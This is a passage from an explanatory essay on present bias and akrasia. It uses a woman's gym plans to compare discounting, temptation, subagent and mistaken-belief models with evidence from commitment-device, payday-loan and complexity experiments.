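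*U* = *u*<sub>0</sub> + β(δ*u*<sub>1</sub> + δ²*u*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *u*<sub>0</sub> is her utility today, *u*<sub>1</sub> is her utility tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which grows with each day of delay. The factor β is present bias, which reduces the weight of everything after today by the same proportion, so it affects how she compares today with tomorrow but not how she compares two later days.

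| How she discounts | Value of the visit on Sunday | Value on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per day | 0.9 × (−6) + 0.81 × 10 = 2.7 | −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3 |
| 50% per day | 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 10 = −0.5 | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 |
| Hyperbola: weight 1/(1 + days of delay) | −6/2 + 10/3 = 0.33 | −6 + 10/2 = −1 |
| β = 0.5, no other discounting | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 |

A woman who discounts by 50% per day never plans to go to the gym and never goes. If she instead discounts along the hyperbola or with β = 0.5, she plans on Sunday to go the next day, then stays at home on Monday. In Laibson's version without other discounting, she plans to go whenever the effort is less than the benefit, but goes only when the effort is less than β times the benefit. With β = 0.5 and a benefit of 10, she will abandon any plan that takes between 5 and 10 units of effort.

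She is a utility maximiser on both Sunday and Monday, because each day she picks the option with the highest utility as she sees it then. But no single ranking of Monday's options fits both her plan and her choice. We also can't tell from the formula whether she is akratic. A β of 0.5 could mean that by Monday she thinks an evening of comfort matters more, or it could measure how strongly the nearby rewards Mele describes motivate her while she still thinks it best to go.

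### Which self's utility counts

Anyone who wants to help her has to decide whether the visit is worth 4, as it would be without present bias, or −1, as it seems to her on Monday evening. Many economists choose 4. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, measure the harm people do themselves through present bias as (1 − β) times the later benefit. For the woman this is 5, the part of the benefit she ignores that evening. An immediate reward worth 5 for going would make the visit worth −6 + 5 + 5 = 4 to her on Monday, and she would go. Gruber and Koszegi use the same reasoning to argue for taxing cigarettes to protect smokers from themselves.

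The main argument for this choice is that present bias has nothing to do with what the gym is like. She knew on Sunday that the visit would take 6 units of effort, and on Monday it still does, except that the effort now comes today instead of tomorrow. She would make the same plan a week or a month ahead, so only her Monday view differs.

A plan does not deserve priority just because someone made it earlier. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Each time Emily reviews the decision, she dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness, although they are good evidence that the subject doesn't suit her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her better judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily has still reasoned badly, since she ignored her own conclusion. Even if she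 has, that doesn't show that she really wants the doctorate.

The woman therefore has the strongest reason to keep to her plan when she learns nothing new between Sunday and Monday. If the visit would have a disutility of 12 on Monday because she slept badly, she should stay at home even without present bias. If she finds week after week that exercise is more miserable than she expected, she has reason to revise the plan. An observer who sees only that she planned to go and then stayed at home can't tell these cases apart.

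### A single self that dislikes temptation

In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model that avoids choosing between selves. Their agent has one stable set of preferences, which covers both the menus she will later choose from and what she picks from them. A tempting option on the menu can make her worse off even if she never takes it.

In the model, *u* measures how good each option is apart from temptation and *v* measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu is

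the largest *u* + *v* on the menu − the largest *v* on the menu.

Suppose that going to the gym has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 0, while staying at home has a *u* of 0 and a *v* of 3. If going is her only option, the menu is worth 4. If she can also stay at home, she still goes, because 4 is more than 3, but resisting the temptation to stay reduces the menu's value to 4 − 3 = 1. If staying at home becomes more tempting and its *v* rises to 5, she stays, and the menu is worth 5 − 5 = 0.

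In both cases, she would pay to remove the option of staying at home. A person with present bias who knew that she would go anyway would have no reason to pay, so the models make different predictions about people who resist temptation. The woman is still a utility maximiser in the temptation model, but her utility function is more complicated. Her stated goal matches *u*, and she falls short of it when resisting temptation is too hard.

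People's choices often don't fit any of these models. Carrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which only a third of participants were fully consistent with some model of time inconsistency or costly self-control. A quarter made choices that violated every such model at least twice.

### People as committees of subagents

In *Why Subagents?*, an essay on LessWrong, John Wentworth suggests that a person may be better described as a committee of subagents, each of which maximises its own utility function and can veto any change. His example is someone who won't swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom when she has pepperoni, and won't swap mushroom for pepperoni when she has mushroom. An indifferent person would switch for a tiny payment, but she wouldn't, so her preferences are incomplete and no utility function over toppings describes them. The usual argument against inconsistent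 preferences is that someone could take your money by leading you through a circle of trades, but this wouldn't work on her because she refuses both swaps.

A committee of two, one who likes pepperoni and one who likes mushrooms, would behave this way. Wentworth argues that for any finite set of options, some committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences that don't run in a circle. This might explain much of people's inertia about exercise. If one subagent cares about fitness and another about money, a woman without a gym membership won't buy one, and a woman who already has one won't cancel it, because one of the subagents would veto the change.

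Vetoes don't so easily explain why someone makes a plan and then drops it. If the fitness subagent has more power on Sundays, the model also needs a theory of when each subagent has power. A commenter on the essay objected that most of the theory's explanatory power comes from the veto rule, and that subagents who can interact in any way could produce almost any pattern of choices. Wentworth largely agreed. Without a definite rule for how subagents reach decisions, the theory is as hard to refute as one that adds a new taste to the utility function for every new choice.

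Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a committee wastes nothing. The table adapts an example from that essay so that it is about exercise.

| | Fitness subagent's utility | Comfort subagent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 1 | 2 |
| Swimming | 2 | 3 |
| Running | 3 | 1 |

Both subagents prefer swimming to stretching. But suppose the woman is stretching and can switch to running, and later from running to swimming. The comfort subagent vetoes the run, so she keeps stretching and never gets to the pool. The two subagents could do better by agreeing in advance that the comfort subagent will allow some switches from stretching to running and the fitness subagent will allow some from running to swimming. If they set the probabilities of these switches so that she runs as often as before, the only overall change is that she swims on some evenings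 when she would have stretched. Both gain 1 unit on each of those evenings. Wentworth concludes that subagents have an incentive to keep making such deals until they act together as a single utility maximiser.

The argument is informal, and it assumes that the subagents expect the same opportunities and can hold each other to their promises. The second assumption looks doubtful for people. The woman can make herself a promise on Sunday, but nothing stops her from breaking it on Monday unless she has arranged outside enforcement.

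### Evidence from commitment devices

A commitment device is a restriction or penalty that a person puts on her own later choices to hold herself to a plan. Someone with stable preferences who never feels tempted has no use for one, because it can only cost her money or remove options she might want. If people seek out commitment devices, that is evidence that they mean their stated goals.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account that they would pay into for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Smokers who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account accepted it. But smokers who were offered it, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests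 at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11).

The account evidently helped some people do what they said they wanted. We learn less about the other 89%, who may not have wanted to quit or may have expected to lose their money. Giné and colleagues also disclose that two of them had roles at stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online. The results can't show which model is right. In a presentation of the study, Giné and colleagues noted that present bias, temptation preferences and models with two selves all predict a demand for commitment if people are partly aware of their own problem.

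Commitment can also backfire. In *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour, as people who underestimate their own present bias would.

The most favourable evidence comes from a study of smartphone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave a randomly chosen group an app feature for setting daily time limits on their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people could not usually override it on impulse. Using the feature was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Use of social media, web browsers and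 YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes a day lower four to six weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that using a phone is partly a habit. Participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance. Becker and Murphy's forward-looking addicts would have started cutting down at once, to make the later reduction easier. The participants' early reduction was only about 12% of what a fully forward-looking version of the model predicts.

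From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, because in their model each day's overuse strengthens the habit. In a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that in the same experiment these problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

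The surveys helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without this help. With the limits, participants reported less mindless phone use and screen time closer to their ideal, but there was no clear effect on their overall well-being. Their stated goal may therefore matter less to their happiness than they suppose.

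### People who commit to opposite goals

Carrera and colleagues ran a harder test of commitment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each person a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the obvious reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself to go. When it required at least 8 visits, 64% chose it, and 49% did so when it required at least 12.

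The researchers also offered contracts that paid $80 only if the person went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. A few people may really want to exercise less, but nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less at the same threshold. No one can sensibly want to commit to both at least 12 visits and at most 11. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth, or accept them because they feel pressure to say yes.

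Even unbiased mistakes can make commitment look more popular than it is. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, 14% will accept it, and most of them won't want it. People who understand their own present bias may also have good reason to refuse a contract. Suppose the woman for whom a visit takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit is so tired on one evening in three that it would take 20 units of effort. A contract that forced her to go every time would gain her 4 units on each of the two normal evenings and lose her 10 on the third, leaving her 2 units worse off over the three evenings. Penalties have a similar drawback, because she has to pay them on evenings when she is right to stay at home.

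Carrera and colleagues therefore used a second measure of what people want, asking gym members how much they would pay for a reward of $1 per visit. On average, members expected to make 12.92 visits with this reward, earning $12.92, but they valued it at $18.30. The most likely reason is that they wanted an incentive to go more often. After allowing for people who simply like to accept offers, the researchers estimate that members valued each extra visit at $1.78 or more, on top of any money they received for it.

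This measure and the contracts gave conflicting results. When the researchers showed people their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate their future visits, people were willing to pay more for a push, but the share who accepted contracts to go more fell by 8 percentage points. People who accepted contracts to go more and refused contracts to go less valued extra visits no more than others did. The contracts also worked just as well on people who had not chosen them. When the researchers randomly assigned participants an offer of $80 for at least 12 visits, attendance rose by 3.5 visits among those who had chosen the contract and by 4.0 among those who had not.

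Allcott and colleagues argue that these problems are less serious for phone limits. Their participants kept limits in place for 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The people who used the limits were also those who said they wanted to cut down and who valued a payment for doing so. This reply seems right for the average participant, though an individual might still have set limits because the survey encouraged it.

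Some people may also use commitment without expecting to fail. In laboratory tasks that required effort or waiting, *Conquering the inner couch potato* found that participants often gave up the easier option in advance. A desire to increase their motivation explained their choices better than an expectation that their willpower would give out.

A single decision to accept a commitment contract is therefore poor evidence of what a particular person wants. The evidence is much better if she pays for the restriction, keeps it for months, and other measures also show that she wants the same change. Even then, it shows only what she wants when she plans. With β = 0.5, the woman would give up as much as 2 units on Sunday to make sure she goes to the gym, and as much as 1 unit on Monday evening to get out of going. Both offers would be sincere. To call Sunday's want her true goal, we need a reason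 to give less weight to Monday's, such as evidence that she has learned nothing since Sunday except that the effort is now due.

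## The view that people misjudge how to get what they want

If the woman's choice on Monday evening rests on a mistake, that is a reason to give it less weight than her plan on Sunday. She may want the same thing on both days, and stay at home only because she underestimates the benefits of exercise or overestimates the effort. On this view, people have fairly simple goals but pursue them with false beliefs or poor reasoning.

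### Socrates on near and distant pleasures

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly does what he believes to be worse. Most people say that someone can know an action is bad and still do it because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates replies that, when pressed, they call a pleasure bad only because it leads to greater pain or deprives them of greater pleasure later. So for them "good" means pleasant and "bad" means painful. Their explanation then becomes that a person did something bad because good overcame him, which can only mean that he accepted a larger amount of bad for a smaller amount of good. Socrates concludes that he must have misjudged the amounts, since nobody who saw the exchange clearly would make it.

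Socrates compares the error to one of eyesight. Pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger when they are near. He says people need an art of measurement that would show them the true sizes at any distance.

In the gym example, the visit takes 6 units of effort on Monday and brings 10 units of benefit on Tuesday. A woman with present bias knows that the benefit is 10 but counts it at half its value. The woman Socrates describes thinks it is 5. Both stay at home, because 5 is less than 6. If both were told the true benefit, only the second would go.

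The argument works only if people care about a single thing that comes in larger and smaller amounts. If comfort and health are different kinds of good, someone could want comfort more while knowing that health matters more. The argument also requires that people always pursue the larger amount once they see it, which anyone who believes in akrasia denies.

### Wrong forecasts of one's own choices

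The false belief that economists have studied most is naivety. A naive person underestimates how present-biased she will be later, so the β she expects to have, written β̃, is higher than her actual β. Someone whose β̃ equals her β is called "sophisticated".

Suppose the woman has twelve free evenings a month and each visit would bring her 10 units of benefit the next day. The effort is 0.5 on the easiest evening, 1.5 on the next easiest, and so on up to 11.5. Her β is 0.5, but she expects it to be 0.9.

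| | Goes if the effort is below | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants in advance | 10 | 10 |
| What she predicts | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| What she does | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 5 |

Suppose a gym charges either $70 a month or $10 a visit, and a customer expects to go nine times a month but will go only five. She will choose the monthly fee, expecting to save $20, and will pay $20 more than if she had paid by the visit.

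*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) reported much the same pattern among 7,752 members of three gyms in New England. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Paying by the visit would have been cheaper for 80% of the monthly members, and the average loss was about $600 over a membership. Gym users predicted 9.50 visits a month, while the actual figure was 4.17.

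Members overestimated how often they would visit and were slow to cancel, letting an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their membership. Some people might choose a monthly fee because they understand their present bias and want to avoid a charge for each visit, but such people would not make either mistake. Members on monthly contracts were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year at a time, even though they paid extra for the freedom to leave each month. Pressure from sales staff could account for most of these findings, but not for the overestimated visits.

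DellaVigna and Malmendier could not rule out a second explanation for the forecasts. Members may have known their own priorities but misjudged how easy it would be to fit in exercise. In that case, what they wanted on Sunday did not conflict with what they wanted on Monday. They signed up expecting free evenings, the evenings filled up, and they were right to stay away each time.

Naivety also explains only part of what the woman in the table does. It explains why she buys the wrong membership, but she would still go only five times a month if she had forecast five. She stays at home on the other evenings because of her β, which describes what she wants when the time comes. Mistaken belief could account for the whole case only if a false belief also affected her choice on the evening itself.

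### Borrowers who expect to borrow again

People who fail repeatedly should eventually learn to expect it. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested this on people who take out payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. The typical charge is $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391% a year. The researchers surveyed 1,205 borrowers in Indiana and checked their answers against a state database of loans.

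On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%. In the control group, 74% borrowed again. Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months were too optimistic by 20 percentage points, but the rest were right on average. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 103 people who knew the field to predict them. On average, they predicted that borrowers would be too optimistic by 30 points.

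Although these borrowers forecast their borrowing accurately, they seem to have wanted to borrow less. The researchers offered some of them $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks, and measured how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. If a borrower expects the offer to cut her chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%, it should be worth about $40 to her. This is because the offer is equivalent to giving her $100 and charging her an extra $100 if she borrows. Her chance of borrowing averages 60% as that charge rises from zero to $100, so the charge costs her about $60. If she values the offer at more than $40, she must want to borrow less than she expects to. Borrowers valued the offer at 30% more than this kind of calculation implies, and the true premium is probably larger because they also disliked risk. When asked directly, 54% said they would "very much" like extra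 motivation to avoid payday debt.

From these answers the researchers estimated an average β of between 0.74 and 0.83 and an average β̃ of between 0.76 and 0.87. The typical borrower therefore has some present bias and is aware of nearly all of it. This is a problem for Socrates, because these borrowers seem to have made the measurement he recommended and are still biased. It also contrasts with the evidence from the gym. The researchers suggest that borrowers learn faster because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and they have a chance to learn every few weeks.

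### Misreading one's own motives

A person can predict her behaviour correctly and still misunderstand it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model someone who will not accept how present-biased she is and so must explain her behaviour in some other way. A student who goes to too many parties comes to believe that parties are more fun than they are. A smoker who smokes more than he intended decides that smoking helps him concentrate.

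Apart from two limitations, the person in the model reasons flawlessly. She remembers what she did but not how things looked to her when she did it, and she interprets her past choices as those of the more patient person she believes she is.

In a simple example with invented numbers, the value of an hour's exercise to the woman is the average of how worthwhile exercise seems to her that month (12 in a typical month) and its lasting value (also 12, though she has to estimate it). Each extra hour is harder than the last, so that without present bias her best number of hours would equal her estimate of an hour's value. With a β of 0.5 she does half that number, but she believes her β is 1.

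| Lasting value she believes in | Hours she does | How worthwhile she later thinks it must have seemed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 × (12 + 12)/2 = 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 × (12 + 8)/2 = 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 × (12 + 4)/2 = 4 | 4 |

She starts with the correct belief and does 6 hours. Looking back, she assumes that she gave the benefits their full weight. If so, she would have done 6 hours only if exercise had seemed worth 0 that month, since the average of 0 and 12 is 6. She therefore lowers her estimate of what exercise is worth and exercises less, but her new behaviour again falls short of what she believes. The process stops in the last row, where her record matches her belief. Heidhues and colleagues call this point a "self-observation equilibrium".

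She now predicts 4 hours a month and does 4. An economist who compared her forecasts with her behaviour would call her sophisticated, though she doesn't know she is present-biased. If she had known her true β, she would have stayed at 6 hours. She does 8 hours less than the patient person's 12, and present bias accounts for 6 of those hours and her false belief for 2. If someone convinced her of her true β, she could recover those 2 hours without becoming any more patient.

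Such a person's mistake shows when circumstances change. Suppose an insurer promises her a reward next month worth 4 units for every hour of exercise. She expects to do 4 more hours but does only 2 more. Heidhues and colleagues point out that the payday borrowers likewise mispredicted how they would respond to the incentive. They also see support for the model in how borrowers change with experience. In the model, people come to act more impatiently until the β that economists infer from their choices matches their mistaken β̃. If borrowers were instead learning the truth about themselves, β̃ should fall towards β. Heidhues and colleagues read the payday data as closer to the model's prediction.

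<br>

That reading is still a conjecture, since they acknowledge that nobody has tested directly for this kind of false sophistication. The model also implies that people do not react to future prices, but smokers cut down when US states announced cigarette taxes in advance. Cigarettes may be an unfair test, because the model is about products that are not physically addictive. Even if the model is right, it relies on present bias as well as false belief to explain people's behaviour.

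### Acting sensibly on a faulty memory

False beliefs caused by forgetting can alone explain why someone's behaviour looks irrational. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give the example of someone hunting for a lost phone in places where it is very unlikely to be. She has forgotten where she last used it and is looking in the best places given what she remembers, but her search looks irrational to an observer who saw her put it down.

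In their model, an agent receives a stream of observations, and a memory process alters the stored record over time, so something recorded correctly an hour ago may be wrong now. The agent uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to infer what the world is probably like, assuming the altered record is accurate. It then chooses, with a little randomness, the best actions given that belief. A single number for each agent sets how fast its memory decays.

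Zhu and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze, where an agent sees an object in one room and must remember it to choose the matching exit from two. Agents with different rates of memory decay made different, plausible mistakes. An observer who knew the maze and the general form of the memory process could infer an agent's rate of decay from fewer than 100 steps. Because all the agents were simulated, the results show that forgetting could produce behaviour of this kind, but not how much human behaviour it does produce.

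Selective memory could lead a woman to skip exercise that she would otherwise think worthwhile. Suppose she values a successful exercise programme at 40 units, and each session takes effort that she counts as 10. She has been to ten sessions and felt better after eight. If she remembers all ten, she might put the chance that exercise works for her at 0.8. A session is then worth 32 units to her, which is well above 10, so she goes. If she remembers only the two bad sessions, she might put the chance at 0.2. A session is then worth only 8, so she stays at home. She has one goal and no inner conflict, and she would change her mind if she read a diary of all ten sessions.

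### Having the facts without working out the answer

People can also go wrong when they have all the information they need. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines that someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", and the correctness of this answer follows from simple arithmetic that you already accept. An ideal utility maximiser would collect the money, because the laws of probability require her to be certain of anything that follows from what she is certain of, but no real person's beliefs meet that requirement.

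A person with false beliefs can still maximise expected utility, but if she cannot work out what her beliefs imply, she lacks the coherent probabilities that the theory requires. So to keep our account of her goals simple, we have to give up part of the theory of how she pursues them.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the assumption that people find the best option. He argued that they lack the information and computing power to do so, and instead look for an option that is good enough. A person selling a house, for example, can settle on an acceptable price, take the first offer that reaches it, and lower the price if no such offer comes. She doesn't need to know every offer she might receive or how likely each one is. Simon later called this approach "satisficing", and the general idea is now known as bounded rationality.

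Simon did not say how good is good enough. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths gave an answer in their work on "resource-rational analysis", which they set out most fully in 2020. They assume that people use the best method of thinking available to them once the cost of thinking counts against it. In symbols, a person picks the method *h* that maximises

expected utility of the choices that *h* leads to − cost of using *h*.

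Suppose the woman is looking for an exercise programme. One hour of research would improve her choice by 4 units on average, a second hour by 2, and a third by 1, and she values each hour of her time at 1.5 units. She should stop after two hours, and even if she then misses the best programme in town, she has spent her time correctly. Lieder and Griffiths use this reasoning to explain well-known biases. For instance, people who estimate a number by starting from an arbitrary figure and adjusting it tend to stop too close to where they started, as they should if each further adjustment takes time and adds little accuracy.

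*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes from choices that could be improved. Using a shortcut is not a mistake if thinking further would take more effort than it is worth. The resulting choice is still "improvable", because someone with the same goals and information and unlimited computing power would choose differently. The woman's friend, who has already compared all the programmes, can therefore help her choose better without implying that she made a mistake.

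Resource-rational explanations carry the same risk as adding tastes to a utility function, because almost any choice is optimal under some assumption about how much effort thinking takes. They explain a choice only when there is independent evidence of that effort, such as people choosing better when they have more time. They also fit poor pension choices, where the decision is hard, much better than they fit the woman on her sofa, who has only two options and worked out the answer on Sunday.

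In a 2010 LessWrong essay, *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon observed that people who say they have a goal often never ask what exactly they are trying to achieve, how they would know if they had achieved it, or which method works best. Instead, they keep doing something loosely associated with the goal. Salamon thought that many people can see the value of these questions when someone points them out but still do not ask them, because the part of the mind used to talk about goals has limited control over the habits and impulses that drive behaviour. For example, a woman might join a gym because her friends did and never compare it with a dance class, which she would have enjoyed. She has no false belief about dance classes, and she did not find the comparison too difficult. Failing to compare options probably explains a good deal of unused gym membership, without any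 hidden wish to stay at home.

### Apparent attitudes to risk where there is no risk

If people often choose badly because a problem is hard, some choices that economists attribute to unusual preferences may be errors. The best-known attempt to show this is about risk. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes several ways people depart from simple calculation when they face gambles. They tend to overvalue a small chance of winning and undervalue a large one, and to do the reverse with losses, which together is called the "fourfold pattern". They also tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

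Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to put a price on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid out what was in it, so the set gave a 10% chance of $25. Under what Oprea calls the "mirror" rule, the experimenter added up the money in all the boxes and divided by 100, so the same set paid exactly $2.50. A mirror involves no risk, so no attitude to risk can justify pricing it at anything other than what it pays.

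Participants mispriced the mirrors anyway, and in the same directions as they mispriced the lotteries. In the main experiment, with 184 people recruited online, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Using 4 boxes instead of 100, to make the arithmetic easier, changed little. With students and five times the money at stake, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both tasks, and was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concludes that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly, and that much of what looks like seeking or avoiding risk is a crude way of valuing anything complicated.

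Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and objected that the experiment had confused people. According to the summary of their case in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu 2025), 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and the other 25% largely priced mirrors at what they paid and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as pricing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Confused answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Prices named at random between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is far too much for a mirror that pays $2.50 and far too little for one that pays $22.50.

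Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics had made two changes at once, dropping everyone who made an error and using the median price instead of the mean. Among people who made no errors, the mean price of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and about 75% of the departures went that way. A person's errors in mirrors were also still linked to their errors in lotteries. Oprea says the questions were meant to train people, and error rates fell as people went through them. In a short response to the blog post, Oprea added that the aim had only ever been to ask what prospect theory describes, not to replace it with "complexity".

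The reply shows that the critics' result is less clear-cut than their graph of medians suggests, but it does not refute the point about random answers. Someone pricing the $2.50 mirror at random between $0 and $25 would err in the direction prospect theory predicts 90% of the time, and someone pricing a $6.25 mirror the same way would do so 75% of the time. We might therefore see a figure of 75% if a minority of even the careful participants sometimes answered carelessly.

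Newer evidence favours the critics. Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and had some of them fill in a table showing what each option would pay in each possible case. The tables showed that people thought there was risk in 12% of the riskless tasks. In problems where someone who calculated correctly would pick the "safe" option half the time, people picked it 71% of the time when they made this error and 53% of the time when they did not. In another experiment, which copied Oprea's way of presenting the tasks, a prominent reminder that there was no risk almost eliminated the pattern. In real gambles, by contrast, people who understood the task were at least as cautious as those who did not, so confusion does not seem to explain their caution.

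These experiments undermine the inference that a pattern of choices is a mistake because people make the same pattern of mistakes in a similar puzzle. They tested general caution over small sums and one other anomaly, but did not retest the fourfold pattern itself. They also do not prove that attitudes to risk are free of error. Bernheim and colleagues found that checks of people's understanding missed many plainly wrong choices in the riskless tasks, so such checks may miss errors in gambles too.

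### Apparent impatience where there is no delay

The same method can be applied to present bias, and therefore to the woman's Monday evening. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to choose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. They then replaced the delays with arithmetic, asking participants to value "$50 shrunk 12 times" by 4% each time instead of "$50 in 12 months". The correct answer is about $30.64. The researchers paid any resulting bonus immediately.

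People marked down the money too much when it shrank a few times and too little when it shrank many times. For example, someone might value $50 shrunk once at $44 and $50 shrunk 84 times at $10, when the correct answers are $48 and about $1.62. She would seem to discount at 12% a step over the short run and about 2% a step over the long run. That looks like impatience in the form of hyperbolic discounting, but here it comes only from guesses that stay too close to the middle.

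In the experiment, this flattening was 86% as strong without delays as with them. Fitting the present-bias formula to the arithmetic answers would have given a β of 0.85, though nobody had to wait for anything. The pattern was also much stronger among people who were unsure of their choices, and it grew when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as awkward sums. These two results do not depend on the comparison with arithmetic puzzles, so the objection that participants confused one task with another does not apply to them.

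Being unsure about a choice does not necessarily mean misjudging it. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they lacked confidence in choices between gambles, most of the top-rated reasons, such as not knowing how the gamble would turn out, did not suggest that a better choice was available. Doubts about delayed payments may have similar causes, although Enke and colleagues told participants to assume that they would certainly receive the money.

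If Enke and colleagues are right, economists should stop inferring present bias from the shape of a discount curve for money. But the woman's problem is that she reverses her plan, and the evidence for such reversals doesn't have to come from those curves. Some experiments look for reversals directly, by delaying both payments by the same amount and seeing whether people switch, and Enke and colleagues find that these experiments do not suffer from the distortion. Difficulty in calculating can make someone misjudge the value of next year's money, but it doesn't obviously explain why the woman would reverse her plan when only the day of the week has changed.

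### The person who knows and does it anyway

The hardest case for the view is a woman who predicts on Sunday that she will stay at home, knows on Monday evening that the visit would take 6 units of effort and bring 10 of benefit, and still stays at home. The experienced payday borrowers come close to this. They forecast their own borrowing, they would pay to reduce it, and they borrow. We should not count every repeat loan as a failure, since borrowing again may be the best thing to do when the rent is due. In the researchers' model, borrowers under a standard $500 cap on loans get 89 to 96% of the benefit that a perfectly consistent borrower would. But the experienced borrowers' willingness to pay for the incentive suggests that some of their repeat borrowing is a failure by their own standards, and that they predicted it.

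Aristotle offered Socrates a partial defence. He said a person can have knowledge without using it, like a drunk man who recites a philosopher's verses. The woman may be able to say that exercise is worth the effort while she is thinking about the sofa. On this account her mistake is a lapse of attention, which could be tested by seeing whether a vivid reminder gets her to the gym. It surely would sometimes, but a reminder would not help Bratman's drinker, Sam, who has the relevant thought in mind and says it aloud as he drinks.

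It helps to ask whether the person would avow the belief that the explanation attributes to her. Gym members did avow theirs when they told researchers how often they expected to go. The woman looking for her phone would avow hers too. The smoker in the model of Heidhues and colleagues would, at least in principle, sincerely say that smoking helps him concentrate. In each case we can identify the belief without looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and we can try correcting it. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-time payday borrowers who learned about the fees and the likelihood of borrowing again went on to borrow less, as we would expect if a false belief was part of the reason they borrowed.

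Errors of calculation are different, because someone who pays $6 for boxes that return $2.50 need not believe that they return $6. She has made a rough guess and would abandon it if someone did the sum for her. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes in choices over time were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They seem to have seen their choices as attempts at the right answer and to have welcomed a better one.

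On the sofa, the woman might say that the gym never does her any good, and her diary would show that she was wrong. Or she might say that a visit would do her exactly as much good as she thought on Sunday, bet money on it, and still not get up when a friend reminds her. In that second case, a hidden belief that the benefit is only 5 would explain why she stays on the sofa, but β = 0.5 already explains that, and the belief would have no effect on anything she says or bets.

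## The view that people have no single utility function to discover

The explanations so far disagree about why the woman stays at home, but they mostly assume that she has definite wants, even if she has several. The most sceptical view denies that she has definite wants. On this view, when her doctor asks whether she wants to exercise, she puts together an answer on the spot rather than looking up a stored number, and she might have answered differently if asked a different question. Psychologists call preferences that people form this way "constructed".

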